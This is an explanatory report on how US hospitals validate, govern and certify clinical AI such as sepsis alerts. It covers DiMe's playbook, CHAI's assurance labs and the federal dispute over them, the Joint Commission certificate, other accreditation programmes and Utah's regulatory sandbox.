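DiMe offers several ways to validate a tool, and a cautious hospital might use three of them in turn. It could first run the sepsis tool on old records, where it already knows which patients had sepsis, and then on current patients with the alerts hidden from staff. Finally, it could switch the alerts on in one ward and collect feedback. Hiding the alerts is especially useful for sepsis, because staff who see a correct alert may treat the patient early enough to make the alert look false.

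After launch, the hospital would follow DiMe's *Monitor for value*, checking the incoming data every day and tracking the tool's accuracy, including for patients of different races, ages and languages. It would also record how often staff override alerts and what happens to patients. A named person would be responsible for the tool. If performance fell too far, the hospital would pause and recalibrate it, and retire it if necessary. DiMe treats a retrained model as a new clinical tool that needs validating again. Before extending the alert from one unit to ten hospitals, the health system should have evidence of benefit from the pilot and no unresolved safety problems.

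This procedure is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision, choosing the threshold for acting, to the hospital. A hospital with only 20 sepsis cases could easily mistake bad luck for a failing tool, or miss a real decline. The playbook also assigns tasks to a chief medical information officer, a chief data officer and a data science team, all of which a small hospital may lack.

### The 2026 governance project and its 82% figure

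In July 2026 DiMe launched a second project, Operationalizing AI Governance in Healthcare. Its title sponsor is Qualified Health, an AI company, and its partners include the FDA and Mass General Brigham. Credo AI and Ferrum, which also work with CHAI, are partners too. In *Operationalizing AI governance in healthcare*, DiMe promises to organise existing guidance instead of writing another framework, and to have practical resources ready by November 2026. The planned materials include a charter template for governance committees, a toolkit for sorting AI tools by risk, and a plain-language guide to performance measures.

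To show why hospitals need this, DiMe (2026) cited a survey of more than 230 health systems in which 82% had "little or no governance process in place" for the AI they already used. It did not name the survey, but the figure probably comes from a 2025 survey of 233 health systems by the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) and Eliciting Insights, a market research firm. HFMA's *Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy* (2025) reported that 18% had a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy, which leaves 82% that did not.

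If this is the source, DiMe's wording is too strong. HFMA (2025) counted a programme as mature only if it had both a later-stage governance structure and an evolving or complete strategy. A hospital with a good governance committee but no strategy would fall into the 82%. In the same survey, 70% of chief financial officers said they had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% in 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

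The survey still supports DiMe's broader case. More than a third of the health systems already investing in AI had no formal policy on how it may use data, and over 80% said they lacked the resources to identify, select and implement AI. But the survey drew on HFMA's members, who work in finance and may not know much about how their hospitals oversee clinical tools.

### The DiMe Seal

DiMe also evaluates products through the DiMe Seal, which the AMA describes as an evidence-based framework for evaluating digital health software. The federal agency that runs Medicare recognises the Seal as an "on-ramp" to the Medicare App Library, which is meant to help Medicare patients find good digital health tools.

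The Seal covers digital health software in general, not just clinical AI. It cannot replace local validation, and although it offers a route into an app library, it does not guarantee that Medicare will pay for the software.

### How much do the guides overlap?

DiMe has close ties to both the AMA and CHAI. Jennifer Goldsack, DiMe's founder and chief executive, left in 2026 to become the first leader of the AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI. The AMA set up the centre in 2025, and it has so far surveyed doctors about AI and wearable devices. The AMA probably announced Goldsack's move after 21 July, when DiMe still quoted her as its chief executive. A month before the announcement, the two organisations published a joint framework on doctors' responsibilities as digital tools and AI develop.

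DiMe's link with CHAI is Lucy Orr-Ewing, CHAI's head of policy, who wrote a post with Miller on DiMe's website praising the playbook. The post, *The Last Mile of AI Implementation*, describes the two organisations' work as complementary, with CHAI and others supplying the principles and DiMe supplying the "how". For example, CHAI's model card lists what a developer should disclose, and DiMe's playbook shows a hospital how to use the card when buying and testing a tool.

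That division has become less clear since CHAI released its own playbooks in May 2026. For example, all three organisations now offer guidance on setting up the committee that will decide on the sepsis tool. DiMe's playbook lists the committee's duties and who should carry them out, and DiMe has promised a charter template from its new project. Healthcare Dive reported that CHAI's playbooks also cover creating a governance committee and a framework for assessing tools. Slides published by CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, advertise ready-to-use CHAI worksheets, registers and checklists. The AMA's eight-step toolkit, described in its *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, begins with executive accountability and a working group.

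A hospital needs only one committee, and any of the three guides would probably be enough to set it up. They differ mainly in how they are organised. CHAI divides its guidance by function, such as policy, data management and staff training, while DiMe's follows a tool from selection to wider use. A hospital with a particular product in mind may find DiMe's easier to follow. One that wants the Joint Commission's new certificate has a reason to start with CHAI's, because CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) says the guidance "directly informed" the certification programme.

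DiMe's governance project could reduce the duplication if it shows hospitals where the existing guides overlap, but it would add to the duplication if it only produced another charter template.

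## Who should certify clinical AI, and what do today's certificates cover?

Most of the certificates available in December 2026 cover how an organisation manages AI. The best known, launched by the Joint Commission in June 2026, assesses a hospital's policies and oversight. A hospital can earn it without any outsider measuring how well its sepsis tool detects sepsis. CHAI's labs would have done that measuring, and the federal health department eventually turned against CHAI in the argument over who should do it.

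### The comparison with licensing doctors

Staff committees at American hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies, so they do not have to assess every doctor's competence from scratch. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a December 2025 JAMA commentary, the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out that no such agency exists for AI. Thousands of hospitals may therefore have to evaluate the same product separately, and the scholars argue that a rational system would do much of this work once.

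Research has found that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally, but only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and hospitals that small are more likely to trust the vendor.

The comparison has limits. A doctor's skills carry over to a new hospital more reliably than a sepsis model's accuracy does, and hospitals still supervise the doctors they hire.

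### Who could do the certifying?

Private labs could spread the cost of testing across many hospitals without waiting for Congress to expand the FDA. But they may not be independent, because the organisations with the best data and staff often build AI themselves.

**The hospital** knows its own patients and can switch a tool off the same day it finds a problem. But many hospitals lack the staff to test a tool properly, and a hospital that has just bought a tool has a reason to conclude that the tool works.

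**Government** is the only candidate that can force a vendor to produce evidence. Michelle Mello of Stanford, a founding partner of CHAI, argued for a federal role before a House subcommittee. In *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption* (2025), she wrote that hospitals were slow to adopt AI largely because they did not trust it, and that policy could help by ensuring that developers and users assess and disclose its risks. The obstacle is money. Palmieri and colleagues note that the FDA concentrates its enforcement on automated AI with no doctor involved, and that covering everything else would require a much larger budget, though the spending might pay for itself by reducing duplicated work.

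**Medical societies** know what good care looks like in their own field and can recruit specialists as reviewers. Certification by a society suits radiology, where one profession uses most of the tools, better than sepsis, where emergency doctors, intensive-care doctors and nurses all deal with the alerts.

Hospital accreditors already inspect hospitals and have more leverage over them than any other private body, because hospitals need accreditation to bill insurers. The Joint Commission covers more than 22,000 organisations, according to HIT Consultant (2025). But its inspectors assess organisations, and testing a product would require patient data and statistical staff.

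Testing a tool and inspecting the hospital that uses it are separate jobs. An accreditor is the natural choice to inspect the hospital, but there is still no obvious candidate to test the tool.

### The objections to CHAI's labs

Startups and investors objected within days of CHAI's relaunch in March 2024. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Politico that several of the proposed reviewers ran AI incubators, whose products could compete directly with the products they reviewed. Punit Soni, who heads the startup Suki AI, warned of regulatory capture, in which dominant companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Reader (2024) reported both objections, along with CHAI's replies.

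Both critics had money at stake. Yoo's firm invests in startups that the labs would have tested, and Suki competes with Microsoft to sell software that reduces doctors' paperwork. Yoo's factual point is still sound, because Duke, Mayo and Stanford do build clinical AI.

Anderson replied that startups could join CHAI and help set the standards. He said CHAI would be a failure if only universities and large technology companies led it. John Halamka, CHAI's chair, promised membership fees on a sliding scale. Michael Pencina of Duke later told Fierce Healthcare that large technology companies held only one of the board's seven votes. All three were defending their own organisation, and Halamka and Pencina worked for institutions proposed as lab hosts.

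By October 2025 Anderson counted 700 startups among CHAI's 3,000 members and said each company had only one seat in a working group. But Gizmodo reported that founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors.

These replies address Soni's concern about who writes the standards, but not Yoo's. A startup that joined CHAI would still have had to hand its product to a lab run by a possible competitor. Barring labs from testing products that compete with their own would have been a better answer, although it would have left fewer labs to do the testing.

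In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic donated ten enterprise licences, with up to 2,000 seats, to CHAI's programme for public health agencies, PYMNTS reported. The gift has no known connection to any certificate, but it is relevant to the question of corporate influence because it may give both companies an advantage with agencies that later buy AI.

Shamim Nemati of UC San Diego had a different objection. He wanted government-regulated clinical trials at several sites, including some outside the large academic centres. Such trials would be a stricter test than the before-and-after study of COMPOSER, the university's sepsis model, which he helped develop.

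Anderson answered that the labs would cost less than multi-site trials because they would use past data. That is true, but past data can show only whether a tool would have flagged the right patients, while a trial can show whether patients do better when nurses see the alerts. Trials are too slow and expensive to run for every tool and update, but they make sense for a sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals.

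### How the federal government turned against CHAI

Biden administration officials supported CHAI partly because the FDA was short of staff. Robert Califf, then the agency's commissioner, said at CHAI's launch that overseeing AI was "too large to be contained within the FDA". Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT, and Troy Tazbaz, who led the FDA's digital health centre, sat on CHAI's board as non-voting observers.

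Republicans saw this as a conflict of interest. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the labs showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency might consider anything useful CHAI produced, but that neither worked for the other. On 18 June, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA in a letter not to outsource its role to organisations that gave small businesses no place in their governance. Pencina called that description of CHAI false.

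Tripathi and Tazbaz had left the board by early July. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that his new post as the health department's chief AI officer could create conflicts, and that he was not leaving because of any problem with CHAI. The FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. Neither Tripathi nor the FDA mentioned the letter, although it had arrived less than three weeks earlier.

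The department kept promoting the labs after the observers left. In September 2024 its deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced a national network of labs. Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant. The department's AI plan, published days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, cited the JAMA proposal and suggested that the government might support public-private testing.

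CHAI expected to have a good relationship with the new administration. It met Trump's transition team and several agencies, and Anderson attended a White House event in July 2025. That October, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". They said the department would not let any private group act as a government-backed regulator or make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, shared the article and called CHAI a "cartel".

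O'Neill and Makary's main accusation was wrong, since CHAI never had any regulatory power and had abandoned the labs months earlier. They had a better case about CHAI's influence, because federal officials had sat on its board while the department was considering outside testing, and CHAI was an obvious candidate to organise it. They offered little evidence for their own alternative. They cited the popularity and speed of an AI tool that FDA staff used for scientific reviews, but those are of little use in judging whether a hospital's sepsis tool is safe.

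Fierce Healthcare reported in February 2026 that O'Neill was leaving the department. It is unclear whether the department's view of CHAI has changed since. In July 2026 the FDA became a partner in the Digital Medicine Society's governance project, but that is consistent with the 2025 article, which welcomed private groups that advised on good practice.

Federal rules are still under discussion. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. In October 2026, the agency received advice on possible frameworks for regulating devices that use generative AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

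#### Why did Amazon and Microsoft leave?

It is not known why Amazon and Microsoft left the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* reported on 10 October 2025 that Amazon had not renewed its membership and that Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company linked its decision to the administration. Microsoft later left, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, gave up his seat on CHAI's board.

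Fierce Healthcare attributed both departures to the O'Neill and Makary article. The timing makes that plausible, especially since both companies have many other dealings with the government, but Amazon may have decided to leave before the article appeared. Anderson said that no hospitals or other care providers left and several joined, including Emory and the University of Texas.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

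The Joint Commission and CHAI announced their partnership in June 2025, four months before the attack. They planned to publish guidance first and detailed playbooks next, and then to offer a certificate.

The guidance came out in September 2025. To prepare it, the Joint Commission surveyed its accredited hospitals and reviewed existing frameworks, including those of CHAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A hospital following it would get validation and bias data from the sepsis tool's vendor, test the tool on its own patients, and monitor it more closely than lower-risk software. The hospital would also report safety problems confidentially to an independent body.

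The guidance is vague about when to involve patients. It advises telling them about AI that directly affects their care "when appropriate" and seeking consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues ask whether every radiology report would then need a disclaimer. The guidance leaves that decision to hospitals.

CHAI's May 2026 playbooks turn the guidance into procedures. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes them as a practical framework for organisations seeking the certificate, which the Joint Commission launched the following week.

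The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certificate is voluntary. It is open to organisations the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification*. It covers five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, checking that tools are safe and effective, and training staff and informing patients. Reviewers may look for evidence such as a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Hospitals also need a list of the AI products they use and a record of changes to them.

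The Joint Commission left the details to hospitals. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that it had considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee. It dropped the idea because one person may do several jobs at a small hospital, where the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. Hospitals also decide which tools their governance should cover. Walders would include a CT scanner but not an AI washing machine in the laundry.

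This makes the certificate attainable for a clinic with few staff but less informative, because two certified hospitals could set very different limits on how many sepsis cases their tools may miss. There is also a conflict of interest, since CHAI's members include many of the hospitals that will be evaluated for the certificate.

Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) announced the first certificate on 29 July. The New Jersey system has 18 hospitals and had run its own AI governance for four years, and certification took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the health system compared the tracing of each tool to a hospital survey, the on-site inspection by accreditors. That suggests a check on practice as well as paperwork.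 But three weeks is too short to collect meaningful new data on how a range of tools affects patients.

Hackensack Meridian appears to be the only holder announced so far. Anderson said many of CHAI's health systems were preparing to apply.

#### What happens to a hospital that does not comply?

Hospitals face no direct penalty for ignoring the guidance. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not made it part of its accreditation requirements. If it did, ignoring the guidance could put a hospital's ability to bill insurers at risk.

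The guidance may already matter in court, because judges can consider respected guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care. If a sepsis tool missed a case, the doctor could cite the guidance to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. A small hospital might answer that it could not afford the checks, and courts may take its resources into account.

### Other certificates and testing programmes

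URAC, an accreditation body, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, announced AI certification programmes in late 2025. Fierce Healthcare describes these as ways for care providers and developers to align their practices with technical and ethical standards. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives one organisation's account of going through URAC's process, which examines AI governance.

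The American Heart Association is setting up a lab with the company Dandelion Health to validate predictive AI for heart disease and related conditions, a plan closer to CHAI's original idea. Covering a single disease area makes it easier to assemble suitable data and expert reviewers. The plan's main advantage over CHAI's is that the association is not a hospital system with its own tools to sell.

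The American College of Radiology announced its accreditation programme on 1 December 2026, with ten pilot sites due to start in early 2027. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will examine areas including local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. It will also cover some imaging AI that the FDA does not regulate.

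The college has run a less formal recognition scheme since June 2024. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities were participating. The college planned the scheme as a forerunner to accreditation and expects to retire it once accreditation begins. The college's registry tracks how imaging AI performs in practice and could eventually give reviewers real results to examine.

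The table compares the programmes. A dash means that the published accounts cited above do not settle the point.

| Assessor | What it assesses | When | Who pays | What follows from failure | Known holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | A healthcare organisation's AI governance | Since June 2026 | The applicant, by type and size | No certificate; no direct penalty | One |
| American College of Radiology | A radiology facility's use of AI | Pilots in early 2027 | – | – | None yet |
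| URAC | An organisation's AI governance | Announced in late 2025 | – | – | – |
| Consumer Technology Association | AI practices of providers or developers | Announced in late 2025 | – | – | – |
| American Heart Association and Dandelion Health | Predictive AI tools for heart disease | In development | – | – | – |

Only the heart lab would test the tools themselves. Nothing in the table would suit a hospital that wants an outside judgement on a sepsis product.

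### State testing programmes

States have begun to test clinical AI under their own supervision. A regulatory sandbox lets a company use a product for a limited time in ways the normal rules might prohibit, while a regulator watches and gathers evidence. Utah created one in 2024. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, recommends it as a model in *Utah shows how states should regulate AI in healthcare* (2026), arguing that the state can learn how tools perform before writing permanent rules.

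Utah's best-known pilot involves Doctronic, whose AI helps renew existing prescriptions. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every request. Even so, in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). The board that licenses Utah's doctors therefore disagrees with the state office that tests AI.

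In October Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The pilots have outside evaluators, who could provide some of the independence that CHAI wanted from its labs and would see the tools in actual use.

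Utah also published a draft law on 24 November. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that it would sort tools by what they do before a clinician decides:

- An assistive tool suggests something and waits for a clinician's decision. A sepsis alert would probably belong here.
- A directive tool acts first, under an approved written protocol. A sepsis tool that ordered blood tests by itself might qualify.
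- An integrated autonomous tool diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review by a clinician.

Other states may choose different rules. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. Trump has issued an executive order meant to override state AI laws in favour of a national framework. Anderson supports a federal sandbox bill from Senator Ted Cruz, but Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes* found no consensus in the field.

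A sandbox also needs a standard for success. Anderson asked at a *Newsweek* event whether a sepsis algorithm should be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate, and said nobody knew. A single accuracy figure would be a poor standard, because in a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. A regulator would need to set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and then check what happened to patients.

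Anderson told Hughes in December 2026 that a lack of proof is a bigger obstacle than policy. That view suits CHAI, which offers hospitals and vendors ways to produce such proof, but Mello's testimony about low trust and the gaps in local testing support it. Utah's pilots could help if the evaluators publish missed cases, false alarms and patient outcomes in enough detail for hospitals elsewhere to compare with their own.
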